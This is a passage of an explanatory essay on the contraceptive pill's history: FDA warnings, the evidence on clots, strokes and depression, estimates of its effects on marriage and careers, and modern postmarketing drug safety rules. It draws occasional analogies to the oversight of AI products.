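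In June 1970 the FDA ordered manufacturers and pharmacists to give every woman on the pill a short, plain-language leaflet about its benefits and risks. Sobel calls this a novel step for the agency, which until then had relied on doctors to pass on warnings. In 1978 the FDA required a much fuller version. Sobel also credits the new evidence with a shift to lower-dose pills. Pills with more than 50 micrograms of oestrogen fell from 38.1 per cent of the American market in 1973 to 17.1 per cent in 1980. Overall use of the pill also fell, and doctors increasingly steered it towards young women who did not smoke.

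Information about the risk reduced the use of high-dose pills slowly and did not end it. In January 1988, almost eighteen years after the British, Swedish and Danish figures came out, an FDA committee recommended that companies stop selling contraceptive pills with more than 50 micrograms of oestrogen, since weaker ones prevented pregnancy just as well. *Oral Contraceptives with Estrogen Levels Above 50 MCG Should Be Discontinued* (1988), in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, reported that American doctors were still writing a little under two million prescriptions a year for the stronger pills. The FDA's own reviewer agreed with the committee but said that the agency could withdraw an approved drug only if it found an imminent hazard or showed that the drug was unsafe for its approved use, and then only after offering the company a hearing. Searle maintained that nobody had shown any link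 between the oestrogen dose and cardiovascular harm.

### The risk today, and the trial that would have found it

Modern pills contain much less oestrogen, but they still cause clots. The 2025 review *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis* cites a pooled odds ratio of 3.5 for clots in the veins, against a background of 1.9 to 3.7 cases per 10,000 women a year, which means roughly five to nine extra cases per 10,000 users a year. The absolute numbers are hard to compare with those of the 1960s because doctors now have scans that detect clots they would have missed then. In 1995, researchers established that a mutation called factor V Leiden makes some women more vulnerable, and women can now have a test for it before they start the pill.

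For stroke, the best evidence comes from Denmark, where national registries let researchers link prescriptions to hospital diagnoses for the whole population. *Stroke and myocardial infarction with contemporary hormonal contraception* (Yonis, Løkkegaard and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,025,691 women aged 15 to 49 over 22 million woman-years. Women on the combined pill had 39 ischaemic strokes (strokes caused by a blocked artery) per 100,000 woman-years, compared with 18 among women using no hormonal contraception. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the relative risk was 2.0. The pill was associated with 21 extra strokes per 100,000 woman-years, or one for every 4,800 women who take it for a year. Heart attacks were also more common among women on the combined pill, at 18 per 100,000 woman-years compared with 8.

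This was a cohort study, so the women chose their own contraception, and the users may have differed from the non-users in ways that the registries do not record. However, women with a device in the womb that releases a progestogen but no oestrogen had almost the same stroke rate as the non-users. This counts against the idea that women who choose hormonal contraception are simply more prone to stroke, though women who choose the device may also differ from women who choose the pill.

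Randomly assigning women to the pill or to another method would deal with confounding, but the trial would have to be enormous. For two groups of equal size with event rates r₁ and r₂, a standard approximation gives the observation time needed in each:

woman-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With the Danish rates, r₁ is 0.00039 and r₂ is 0.00018, so the trial needs about 101,000 woman-years in each group. That is 126 times the experience Searle submitted for the pill, and the company would have needed the same amount from women using something else. Researchers would then have compared about 40 strokes in one group with about 18 in the other.

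Vein clots were the pill's main danger in the 1960s, and they would have been easier to find because the difference between users and non-users was larger. If one user in 2,000 had a clot each year and non-users had about a sixth as many, the formula gives about 26,000 woman-years per group. A trial before approval could not have been that large, but a study afterward could have been, because hundreds of thousands of women asked for the pill in its first year. If someone had signed up 26,000 of them in the second half of 1960, along with as many similar women who were not on the pill, and followed them all for a year, the difference might have shown up by early 1962, when DeFelice was waiting for more data. There would have been only about 13 clots among users and two among non-users, so losing touch with even a few patients could have spoiled the result. The women also would not have been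 assigned to the groups at random.

Vessey and Doll's shortcut, a case-control study, was not available so early because it works only once a product is common enough to turn up among the controls. In their first batch, just 9 per cent of controls had taken the pill. Researchers in the United States, where millions of women had taken the pill by 1964, could probably have done such a study a couple of years sooner than the British did.

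According to the book *Medicating Modern America*, nobody had envisioned large studies of this kind when the FDA approved the pill. They began at the end of the decade. The American Cancer Society started a seven-year comparison of 5,000 users with 5,000 non-users, and in 1968 and 1969 about 1,400 British family doctors recruited 23,000 women who were taking the pill and 23,000 who never had.

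## Does the pill cause depression, and why is this still disputed?

Some women in the first trials complained of depression. Researchers have since studied the records of millions of women and still disagree about whether the pill affects mood.

### A million Danish women

*Association of Hormonal Contraception With Depression* (Skovlund, Mørch and colleagues, 2016) used Denmark's linked national registries to follow 1,061,997 women aged 15 to 34 between 2000 and 2013. The study excluded women who had already had depression or taken antidepressants. It counted each woman's first antidepressant prescription and first diagnosis of depression at a psychiatric hospital.

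Women on the combined pill were 1.23 times as likely as non-users to start an antidepressant. The study included 133,178 first prescriptions, so the 95 per cent confidence interval was narrow, at 1.22 to 1.25. The relative risk of a hospital diagnosis of depression was only 1.1. Among girls aged 15 to 19 on the combined pill, the relative risk was 1.8 for starting an antidepressant and 1.7 for a diagnosis. The relative risk of starting an antidepressant was higher with other hormonal methods: 1.34 for progestogen-only pills, 1.6 for the vaginal ring and 2.0 for the patch.

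Far more young women start an antidepressant than have a clot or a stroke, so an increase of 23 per cent matters even though it is much smaller than the sixfold risk of clots that Vessey and Doll found. About 1.7 in every 100 non-users started an antidepressant each year. If the pill caused the whole difference, it would account for roughly 380 extra first prescriptions per 100,000 woman-years, 18 times the 21 extra strokes in the later Danish study. A stroke is usually much worse than a course of antidepressants, but it still matters a good deal whether the increase is real.

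The relative risk also changed with length of use. It barely rose in the first two months, peaked at 1.4 around six months and was back to 1.0 among women who had used hormonal contraception for seven to ten years. Perhaps women adapt to the hormones, or perhaps those who felt worse had stopped by then.

Jensen (2016), in *Hormonal Contraception*, replied that bias was a more likely explanation than the hormones. He is a gynaecologist and declared consulting work for drug companies. (The Danish team had industry ties too. One member had consulted for Lundbeck, which makes antidepressants.)

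### The opposite result in Sweden and Finland

*Hormonal contraception and the risk of suicidal behaviour* (Aleknaviciute, Lu and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,039,988 Swedish women aged 15 to 50 between 2006 and 2013. It mainly studied suicide attempts but also counted diagnoses of depression. Women taking the combined pill were diagnosed with depression at a rate about a fifth lower than non-users (hazard ratio 0.78). *Use of systemic hormonal contraception and depression* (Toffol, Partonen and colleagues, 2023) compared 23,480 women in Finland who were newly diagnosed with depression with 93,920 women of the same ages who were not. Current users of hormonal contraception had lower odds of depression (odds ratio 0.82).

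The Swedish and Danish results differ partly because the teams counted different things. The Swedish national register covers hospitals and specialist clinics but mostly misses family doctors. In Stockholm, where the researchers could add family doctors' records, non-users had 12.3 diagnoses per 1,000 woman-years, compared with 4.2 nationally, and the hazard ratio for the combined pill was 0.85. The Danish headline figure counts antidepressant prescriptions, which were about six times as common as hospital diagnoses, and doctors also prescribe these drugs for other conditions. Sweden's 0.78 is therefore better compared with Denmark's 1.1 for hospital diagnoses. That narrows the gap, but the Danish figure still suggests slight harm, while the Swedish one suggests protection.

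The two countries' results are closer for teenagers. Among Swedish girls aged 15 to 18, the hazard ratio was 1.23 for progestogen-only pills, 1.40 for patches and rings, and 1.54 for progestogen-only methods such as implants and hormonal coils. For the combined pill, it was 1.04 nationally, which is compatible with no effect, and 1.18 in Stockholm.

### Women who feel worse stop

A woman whose mood worsens on the pill can stop taking it, and many studies then count her as a non-user. The women still taking it after several years are mostly those it suits. Epidemiologists call this healthy-user bias.

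An invented example shows how much the results can change when women who are sensitive to the pill stop taking it. Suppose 1,000 women start the pill and 1,000 similar women do not. Each group includes 100 sensitive women, whose yearly risk of depression is 5 per cent off the pill and 15 per cent on it. The other 900 have a risk of 2 per cent either way. In the first year there are 33 cases among users and 23 among non-users, a relative risk of 1.4. Suppose all 100 sensitive users then quit. In the second year the remaining 900 users have 18 cases, or 2 per cent. The non-users, now 1,100 with the women who quit, have 28 cases, or about 2.5 per cent, so the relative risk falls to 0.79. The pill in this example raises the risk for one woman in ten and protects nobody, but a researcher who saw only the second year would conclude that it prevents depression.

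A plausible amount of quitting is enough to do this. In the Danish study, 10 per cent of women stopped using their product within the first year. Skovlund and colleagues tried to limit the problem by counting a woman as a user for six months after she stopped.

Another remedy is to track depression from when a woman first takes the pill. *Population-based cohort study of oral contraceptive use and risk of depression* (Johansson, Vinther Larsen and colleagues, 2023) did this with 264,557 women in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. In the first two years of use, women had 1.71 times the rate of depression of women who had not taken the pill (the paper's results section gives 1.79). After two years, the ratio for women who continued was 0.94. Over a lifetime, women who had ever used the pill had a rate only 5 per cent higher. The study's weakness is that participants had to recall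 how old they were when they started the pill. They were between 37 and 71 when they joined the study, and most had started the pill in the 1970s or early 1980s.

Several of these studies contain two comparisons, one that drop-out can easily distort and one that it distorts less:

| Study and outcome | More open to drop-out | Less open to drop-out |
|---|---|---|
| Skovlund and colleagues, first antidepressant | 1.23, against all non-users | 1.7, against women who had never used hormonal contraception |
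| Skovlund and colleagues, first antidepressant | 1.23, against all non-users | 1.6, the year after starting against the same women before |
| Johansson and colleagues, depression | 0.94, after two years of use | 1.71, in the first two years |
| Aleknaviciute and colleagues, suicidal behaviour | 0.80, against all non-users | 1.05, the same women on and off the pill |

The figure goes up every time, as expected if sensitive women are stopping the pill. This also makes the Finnish result easier to understand. Toffol and colleagues started with women who were already collecting prescriptions in 2017, excluded those who already had depression, and looked for new cases over the next two years. Many women who reacted badly would have stopped before the study began.

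Drop-out probably doesn't explain everything, though. Aleknaviciute and colleagues found much the same pattern for suicidal behaviour among new users as in their main analysis. However, they counted a woman as new if she had gone a year without hormonal contraception, so some were going back to a pill they had already tolerated. Women who have never used hormonal contraception are also a poor comparison group. About 80 per cent of Danish women use it at some point, and the rest may be unusual in ways that affect their mental health. The 1.7 could therefore be too high, just as the 1.23 could be too low.

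### What else changes when a woman starts the pill

Comparing a woman with her earlier self removes differences that stay fixed, such as her genes and childhood, but not things that change at about the time she starts the pill, such as a new sexual relationship. To check whether this affected their results, Skovlund and colleagues looked only at women aged 20 to 30, most of whom would already have had sex, and the results held. This check deals with first relationships but not with later ones or break-ups.

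Women also take the pill for reasons other than contraception, such as treating endometriosis. De Corte, Milhoranca and colleagues (2025), in *Endometriosis and risk of depression among oral contraceptive users*, pooled studies from 13 countries and found more depression among pill users with endometriosis than among those without it. Researchers who do not account for such conditions may mistake depression linked to them for an effect of the pill.

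Some differences between users and non-users would hide a harm. Danish package leaflets mention depression, so doctors may steer women with a history of low mood away from hormonal contraception. *Influence of mental health conditions and symptoms on contraceptive use* (Luthuli, Nkala-Dlamini and Nzuza-Moroe, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of girls and young women. In 12 of them, those with mental health problems were less likely to use hormonal contraception.

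Johansson and colleagues used 7,354 pairs of sisters to test whether family background explained the link. If it did, adjusting for a sister's pill use should weaken the association between a woman's own pill use and her depression. The adjustment only reduced the coefficient from 0.51 to 0.48. This is evidence against shared genes and upbringing being the whole explanation, but differences between sisters, such as in their relationships and medical visits, could still contribute to the link.

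To get the pill, a woman usually has to see a doctor or nurse, who may notice that she is depressed. In *Does the use of hormonal contraceptives induce negative metacognitions*, Kennair, Stavang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 757 young women at Norwegian secondary schools. Users of hormonal contraception had the same level of depressive symptoms as non-users, with a correlation of 0.00 between use and symptoms. Yet 13.7 per cent of users were in treatment for depression, compared with 8.2 per cent of non-users. The researchers suggest that users are diagnosed and treated more often because they have more contact with health services, not because the hormones make them more depressed.

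This is a good hypothesis, but the survey is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Students in treatment scored about 14 points higher on the symptom scale than other students, so an extra 5.5 per cent of users in treatment would raise the users' average by less than one point. With 467 users and 290 non-users, chance could move the difference between the groups by more than 1.5 points in either direction. The survey could therefore easily have missed a rise in symptoms large enough to explain the extra treatment. Some of the non-users may also have quit hormonal contraception because of their mood.

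The timing in Denmark also fits the hypothesis poorly. If the appointment itself led to the diagnosis, antidepressant prescriptions should have jumped immediately, but Skovlund and colleagues saw no clear rise until the third month. Follow-up visits could still produce a slower increase.

### One data set, 818 analyses

Researchers using the same records still have to decide which women to leave out, how to define depression and which differences to adjust for. Anouk de Wit, a Dutch psychiatric researcher, and her colleagues tried every combination of these choices they could justify in *Adolescent oral contraceptive use and future major depressive disorder* (De Wit, Anderl et al., 2021). They ran 818 analyses of 534 young women who had used the pill between the ages of 16 and 19 and 191 who had not, looking at whether they had major depression between 20 and 25.

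The odds ratios ranged from 1.08 to 2.18, with a median of 1.41. A team could have reported an increase in the odds of anywhere from 8 to 118 per cent, depending on which defensible method it chose. To check whether chance could explain the overall pattern, the researchers used two permutation tests, which shuffle the data at random and count how often a pattern as strong appears. The tests gave probabilities of 5.2 and 4.6 per cent, on either side of the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

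All 818 results pointed towards harm, which is some evidence that the direction does not depend on who does the analysis. But every analysis used the same 725 women, so if the pill users differed from the others in some way that nobody recorded, all 818 results are wrong in the same way.

### What happens against a placebo

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. *Hormonal contraceptive use and depressive symptoms* (de Wit, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) found 14 randomised trials and could pool 12 of them, with 5,833 women. Depressive symptoms were not significantly worse with any of the contraceptives than with a placebo. The median difference was a negligible 0.04 standard deviations.

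The trials lasted 3.6 cycles on average, so most had ended before six months, when risk peaked in the Danish data. Only one included teenagers. Only five reported whether participants had used hormonal contraception before, and in those five, at most a third were first-time users. A woman who has had a bad experience with the pill is unlikely to volunteer to take it again, so a randomised trial can lose such women before it begins. De Wit and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

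In a Swedish trial, 340 women took either a common combined pill or a placebo for three months. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Common oral contraceptive pill has negative effect on general well-being* reports that the women on the pill scored 4.12 points lower on a 110-point well-being scale, but that the effect on depressed mood was not significant. Another Swedish placebo-controlled trial had just over 200 women and, unusually, did not exclude those with psychiatric disorders or earlier bad experiences of the pill. According to *Effects of Hormonal Contraceptives on Mood*, the pill caused small increases in anxiety, irritability and mood swings in that trial, though some women felt better in the days before their period.

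An average can hide strong reactions in some women. Sundström-Poromaa, a co-author of the second trial, writes that mood got noticeably worse in 24.1 per cent of the women on the pill and 17.0 per cent of those on placebo. If that difference is real, the pill worsened the mood of about one woman in 14, but the trial was too small to tell. A standard calculation shows that a trial would need about 500 women per group, roughly five times as many as this one had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference.

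A trial of 1,000 women is feasible. Even a trial that counted first antidepressant prescriptions would need only about 20,000 woman-years per group at the Danish rates, a fifth of what a stroke trial would need. The placebo is a harder problem, because women who want a contraceptive would have to rely on something else for a year or more. De Wit and colleagues think it would probably be unethical to assign them at random to condoms, which fail much more often than the pill. Researchers most need to study girls starting their first contraceptive, who are also the hardest to include in such a trial.

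### Who might be at risk

Reviews published in 2026 have not settled whether the pill causes depression. *Adolescent Hormonal Contraceptive Use in the Context of Brain Development* (MacSweeney, Dumoulin et al., 2026) finds a consistent association between hormonal contraception and depression in adolescents, but describes the question of cause as far from resolved. *Hormonal contraception and mental health* (Zaidi, Elhassan et al., 2026) calls the evidence mixed, with the most consistent signs of risk for teenagers and for progestogen-only methods. It cites an earlier review of 23 controlled studies, of which 17 found more depression among users, three found less and three found no clear link. That count is weaker evidence than it appears, because studies with the same bias tend to agree.

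The combined pill's average effect on depression in adult women is probably modest or close to zero. The trials make a large average effect unlikely, at least in the first few months and among the kind of women who volunteer. The pill could quite plausibly cause depression in some women, especially adolescents and those in their first months of use, because this would explain why the early figures are high and the later ones low.

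It is harder to say which women these are. *Ongoing or previous mental disorders predispose to adverse mood reporting*, a further analysis of trial data, found that women with current or past mental disorders were more likely to have mood symptoms caused by the pill. By contrast, the Dutch study found a clear association only among women who had not been depressed as teenagers. The trial analysis looked at symptoms within months and the Dutch study at illness years later, but together they don't give doctors a simple rule for identifying the women at risk.

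Some women may be sensitive to hormones in ways that can either improve or worsen their mood. *Poor mood after oral contraceptive use is associated with increased vulnerability* compared women by how they remembered feeling on the pill. Those who had had depression around childbirth were more likely to report that the pill had worsened their mood, but also more likely to report an improvement. If the pill improves some women's mood and worsens others', its average effect could be zero even if it does considerable harm to some.

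### Why clots were easier to settle

Vessey and Doll made a convincing case that the pill causes clots in the veins or lungs with only 84 patients, but data on a million Danish women have not settled whether it causes depression. The main reason is that the relative risk for depression is much smaller. Suppose some other factor, such as a stressful relationship, doubles a woman's chance of starting an antidepressant, and that half of pill users have it compared with a quarter of non-users. The users' risk is then 1.5 times the baseline and the non-users' is 1.25 times, which gives a relative risk of 1.2 even if the pill has no effect. This would account for almost all of the increase found in the Danish data. To produce a sixfold risk of clots, a hidden factor would have to multiply the risk at least six times and be far more common among users, and researchers would probably have noticed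 such a factor.

A clot also happens on a particular day, usually brings the patient to hospital, and is rare enough in healthy young women that a single case can make a doctor suspicious. Depression comes on gradually, and a woman may not mention it for months, if ever. It is also common. The average student in the Norwegian survey scored in the range for mild depression, so a doctor who sees a depressed 17-year-old on the pill has no particular reason to suspect the pill.

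More data of the same kind would not help much. A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, which was already tiny in the Danish data, but it does not account for women who quit, or for relationships and symptoms that the registers do not record. To account for those, researchers would have had to measure women's mood before they started the pill and keep measuring it, even in those who stopped. Without such measurements, any common psychological harm that builds up slowly, including any that chatbots might cause, can remain in dispute after decades of use by millions of people.

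Doctors routinely consider the risk of clots when they prescribe the pill. MacSweeney and colleagues identify mood changes as the main reason women stop using hormonal contraception, but they report that clinical guidelines still contain little about mood.

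## Did anyone assess what the pill would do to society?

Apart from any effects on users' health, such as clots or depression, the pill may have changed when people married, how many women became doctors or lawyers, and how common sex before marriage was. The officials who approved it in 1960 did not try to predict these social changes. Economists published the best-known estimates of them more than forty years later, and some have not held up.

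### Outside the FDA's jurisdiction

FDA officials knew that many Americans objected to contraception on moral grounds. The deputy commissioner acknowledged these moral issues in an undated letter to a member of Congress, which Junod and Marks found in the agency's files, but wrote that "they do not come within the jurisdiction of the FDA". The agency would consider only whether Enovid was safe for its intended use. In 1964 the agency still routinely replied to letters from the public that it was neutral on birth control and that approving a contraceptive did not mean agreeing with contraception.

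This was a fair reading of the 1938 Act, though the same officials had considered the politics when they set the two-year limit.

Politicians avoided the subject too. Catholic bishops had already objected to the idea of including contraception in foreign aid. With a presidential election coming in 1960, neither President Eisenhower nor John Kennedy, the Catholic candidate, wanted to make an issue of the pill. In Britain, the Ministry of Health said in 1955 that it wanted no involvement in testing or approving contraceptives, and a year later the Medical Research Council refused to monitor the new drug.

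The 1960 approval is therefore a precedent for judging whether a product will physically harm its users. Many worries about AI concern its effects on society, and the approval is not an example of a regulator weighing effects of that kind.

An official assessment of the social effects might also have gone badly. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) reports that in 1960, 30 states banned advertisements for birth control and 22 had some general ban on selling contraceptives. A government panel of the time would probably have counted more sex outside marriage as a serious harm, and it might not have thought about women's careers at all. It would also have had little data. Even in 1970, a major national survey of fertility and contraception left out unmarried women because the researchers were reluctant to ask them about the subject.

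### An accident of state law

By 1965, 41 per cent of married women under 30 who used contraception were on the pill. The pill spread at the same time as the women's movement, new household appliances, laws against sex discrimination and the Vietnam War. A researcher who compared the years before and after 1960 could not separate the pill's effects from those of everything else that was changing.

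Unmarried women under 21 mostly got the pill later, and how much later depended on where they lived. In most states they were legally minors, so doctors generally believed a parent had to consent. Some women got round this by telling a doctor they were engaged. An 18-year-old could legally get the pill without her parents' consent in nine states in 1969, and in 30 by 1971.

Many of these states lowered the age of adulthood because the government was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam before they were old enough to vote. Others let "mature minors" agree to their own medical treatment. Few were trying to give teenagers contraceptives. The timing of the changes seemed to have little to do with women's ambitions, so economists treated them as a natural experiment, an event that happens to divide people into groups much as a researcher would.

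Their method is called difference-in-differences, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose half of the college graduates born in 1950 marry before 23 in each of two states. One state gives 18-year-olds access to the pill in 1971 and the other waits until 1974. Among college graduates born in 1953, who turn 18 in 1971, 42 per cent marry before 23 in the first state and 44 per cent in the second. Early marriage has fallen by eight percentage points in the first state and six in the second. A nationwide change could explain six points of the fall in each state, so researchers attribute only the remaining two in the first state to the new law.

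Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, economists at Harvard, did this for all the states at once with an equation of this form:

M = α(state) + δ(birth year) + γP + πA + βX + e

M is 1 if a woman married before 23 and 0 otherwise. The α terms account for lasting differences between states, and the δ terms account for anything that affected all women born in the same year. P is 1 if her state let minors get the pill without parental consent when she was 18, A is 1 if abortion was legal there, X is her race, and e is everything left over. The number of interest is γ, the effect of access to the pill.

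### Marriage, careers and work

Goldin and Katz expected the pill to help women's careers in two ways. A woman starting a long professional training no longer had to choose between abstinence and a serious risk of pregnancy. And if other people were also marrying later, she would still find plenty of possible partners when she finished.

They estimated from the 1980 census records of 60,714 college graduates that access to the pill at 18 reduced the share who married before 23 by two percentage points. By their more cautious calculation, there was about an 8 per cent chance of a result at least this large if the pill had no effect. The evidence was stronger when they allowed each state its own trend. The pill explained between 24 and 37 per cent of the fall in early marriage between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s, depending on how they defined access.

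Their result for careers was more striking but less certain. Women made up 10 per cent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 per cent in 1980. Between 1970 and 1990, the share of college-educated women aged 30 to 49 who worked in law or as doctors, dentists or vets rose by 1.7 percentage points, and Goldin and Katz calculated that the pill could account for 1.2 to 1.6 of those points. But for this calculation they compared women born in different years across the whole country, not women in different states, so anything else that affected the same generation could have produced the same pattern. They argued that laws against sex discrimination came slightly too late to have started the change, but said feminism was the hardest rival explanation to assess.

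In *More Power to the Pill*, Bailey (2006) used the state laws to study women with and without college degrees. Early access appeared to cut the chance of a first birth before 22 by 14 to 18 per cent. It also raised the share of women aged 26 to 30 who were working or looking for work by about four percentage points, from a base of 58 per cent. Women with early access worked at least 68 more hours a year at those ages. They eventually had about as many children as women without it, so Bailey concluded that the pill helped them work by letting them choose when to have children.

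Bailey checked 24 characteristics of the states in 1960, such as wages, poverty and the number of children women had, and only the share of Catholics clearly predicted when a state would change its law. Early access also had almost no effect on births before 19, as expected if the laws mostly helped women aged 18 to 20. These checks make it less likely that feminist attitudes explained both the laws and the later births. But they could not detect mistakes in the data file, and in 2009 Bailey acknowledged errors in how she had formatted the data. The estimated effect on births before 22 fell from about seven percentage points to one or two at most.

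That correction also makes the employment results harder to explain. Those results came from a different survey, but if the pill prevented an early first birth for only one or two women in 100, delayed motherhood can hardly account for four more in 100 joining the workforce.

### Different dates, different answers

In *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (2012), the economist Caitlin Myers found that four earlier studies disagreed about when young women could first get the pill in 35 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. California, for example, gave minors access in 1968 according to Goldin and Katz, but in 1972 according to Bailey. Some laws were ambiguous, but Myers concluded that most of the discrepancies for the pill were errors. She searched statutes, court rulings, medical journals and newspapers to establish new dates.

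When she put those dates into Goldin and Katz's own data, the two-point effect on marriage fell to a hundredth of a point. The effect was also much smaller, and statistically insignificant, when she kept their dates but used a different survey. One possible reason is that Goldin and Katz observed everyone in 1980, when the youngest women were about 23. The graduates among these young women had all finished college on time, while the older graduates included women who had finished later.

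These are the main estimates of how access to the pill without parental consent changed early marriage and motherhood:

| Estimate | Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Goldin and Katz | Marriage before 23, college graduates | −2.0 |
| Same data with dates from Myers | Marriage before 23, college graduates | −0.01 |
| Bailey, as published in 2006 | First birth before 22 | −7 to −9 |
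| Bailey's 2009 correction | First birth before 22 | −1 to −2 at most |
| Myers, all states | First birth before 19 | No clear effect |

Abortion became legal in the same years, in several states around 1970 and nationally through a Supreme Court ruling in 1973. Goldin and Katz, like Bailey, had accounted for whether abortion was legal, but not for whether a minor could have one without her parents' consent. States often gave minors the right to get the pill and the right to have an abortion without that consent at about the same time, so a study that included only one of these rights could attribute the other's effects to it.

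Myers included both. Compared with states where abortion was illegal, the share of women who gave birth before 19 was 2.8 percentage points lower where abortion was legal but minors needed a parent's consent, and 5.0 points (31 per cent) lower where minors could decide for themselves. Where minors could decide, marriages before 19 also fell by 5.5 points, apparently because fewer couples were marrying after an unplanned pregnancy. The published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), reached the same conclusion. Brookings' *What can economic research tell us about the effect of abortion access* reports its estimate that legal abortion reduced teenage motherhood by 34 per cent. Myers told WKAR (2022), an American public radio station, that teenage marriages fell by about a fifth.

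Myers argues that the pill failed to reduce teenage births, despite its effectiveness, because more teenagers started having sex. By her rough calculation, a sexually active young woman born in 1945 had a 63 per cent chance of becoming pregnant within a year, compared with 49 per cent for one born in 1955. But the share who had had sex by 18 rose from 31 to 47 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a pregnancy rate of 20 per cent for the older group (0.31 × 0.63) and 23 per cent for the younger (0.47 × 0.49). The pill could therefore have made pregnancy much less likely for each sexually active woman without reducing the total number of pregnancies. The calculation rests on guesses about how many women used the pill, so it shows only that her result is plausible.

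Myers's evidence against the pill's effect on early marriage and births is strong, partly because the result held when she used a revised set of dates from Bailey and a colleague. It is weaker evidence about careers, which she did not examine. IWPR's review, *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, points out that a girl who knows she will be able to control when she has children may aim for a different career before she uses a contraceptive. This could explain how the pill changed women's work without changing teenage births, though it is difficult to test. Myers also does not dispute separate research linking the pill to large changes in births among married women.

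### What staggered access could and could not measure

Economists could measure these social effects only because states gave young women access to the pill at different times, so there were women without access to compare them with. The states had not planned this, but an AI company could stagger a release on purpose. The method also needs reliable records of who had access and when. No one had compiled such records for the pill, so economists were still arguing about the dates forty years later.

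People can also travel between the groups being compared. Myers cites evidence that 42 per cent of women who had legal abortions in 1971 had travelled from another state. States that gave minors early access to the pill tended to be near New York, where abortion was legal, so earlier studies may have credited the pill with the effect of those trips. When Myers kept only states that had legalised abortion early or were more than 500 miles from the main places offering it, access to the pill appeared to reduce births before 19 by 2.4 points, compared with 6.4 for abortion. The result for the pill would be fairly unlikely by chance alone, but she tried several ways of dividing the sample, so it is not strong evidence.

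Comparing states also leaves out any effect that the pill had everywhere at once. If it made employers across the country more willing to train women, or led young people in every state to marry later because their friends did, the terms for birth year would absorb the change. The estimates therefore describe what happened when unmarried women under 21 could get the pill without asking their parents. They don't measure the total effect of inventing it, which is still hard to separate from the effects of feminism, new laws and the other changes of those years.

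### Benefits and harms

Many of the effects economists looked for are ones most people would now call benefits, such as more education, better jobs and more freedom to decide when to have children. Researchers who designed a follow-up study in 1960 to look only for harm would have had no reason to count women entering law school. They could have documented all the damage and still misjudged whether the pill was good for society.

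Some effects are also hard to classify as benefits or harms. Myers credits the pill with fuelling the sexual revolution, which a Catholic bishop and a 19-year-old student in 1970 might have judged differently. Goldin and Katz expected even the change in women's careers to leave some women worse off. In their model, the pill makes women with good career prospects more attractive as wives, so women with poorer prospects end up with worse matches. All men gain, and so do women on average. They did not estimate how many women lost out.

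## How are medicines approved on incomplete evidence now, and do the promised studies get done?

In 1960 nobody had a legal duty to find out what the pill did to the women who took it. Companies that sell new medicines in the United States now have several such duties, which Congress and the FDA added between 1962 and 2022, often after something had gone wrong.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

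Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it left thousands of children with missing or shortened limbs. In September 1960, three months after the pill's final approval, the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who was new to the FDA. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, she noticed reports of adverse effects in Germany and asked the company for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. While she waited, doctors abroad traced the birth defects to thalidomide.

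Senator Estes Kefauver was already investigating the drug industry and had a bill to tighten the rules. Congress passed a version of it in October 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA had 180 days instead of 60 to review an application, and a drug could no longer reach the market because the agency had missed its deadline. Companies also had to keep records of adverse events and report them promptly. Today, a company must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days, and send summaries every three months for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

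The 1962 law might not have stopped thalidomide. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of drug regulation, quotes two drug researchers who argue this. They say that laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage, and that a drug application of ordinary size might have included too few newborns to show it. If they are right, Kelsey's delay was the main protection for American women, and it helped only because women in other countries were already taking the drug. Waiting teaches a regulator about long-term harm only if people somewhere are using the product and someone is recording what happens to them.

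The reporting rules have a similar weakness. A company must pass on what it learns, but doctors do not have to tell it anything. In the 1960s, many illnesses among women on the pill never reached the FDA's files.

### Looking for harm after approval

The main trials behind FDA approvals mostly have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's report on a study by Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues. If 1,000 patients go six months without a particular harm, the rule of three excludes only rates above one in 167 a year, a weaker limit than Searle's trials gave for clots. A modern application usually contains several trials, so this comparison slightly understates the current evidence, but those trials could still easily miss a harm as rare as the pill's clots.

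Downing and colleagues studied how often such harms turn up later. They took all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and followed them until February 2017. The FDA announced a new safety problem for 32 per cent of the drugs, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). It made 123 announcements in all: 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 other safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first announcement was 4.2 years.

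The pill's warning came quickly by that measure, since doctors got a letter about clots less than three years after its approval. The 32 per cent figure is only a rough guide to how many drugs have hidden risks, because a warning does not establish that the drug caused the harm, and the count leaves out any harm that nobody has noticed yet. Only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn, so the later evidence mostly changed how doctors used a drug.

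Until 2007, the FDA could ask a company for a safety study after approving a drug, but usually could not require one. A law passed that year lets the FDA order a company to study a known or suspected serious risk, and to restrict how a drug reaches patients. An order to do a study is a follow-up condition, meaning a duty attached to an approval to collect specified evidence by a set date. The FDA calls this a postmarketing requirement. If a company agrees to do a study without being required to, the FDA calls it a postmarketing commitment.

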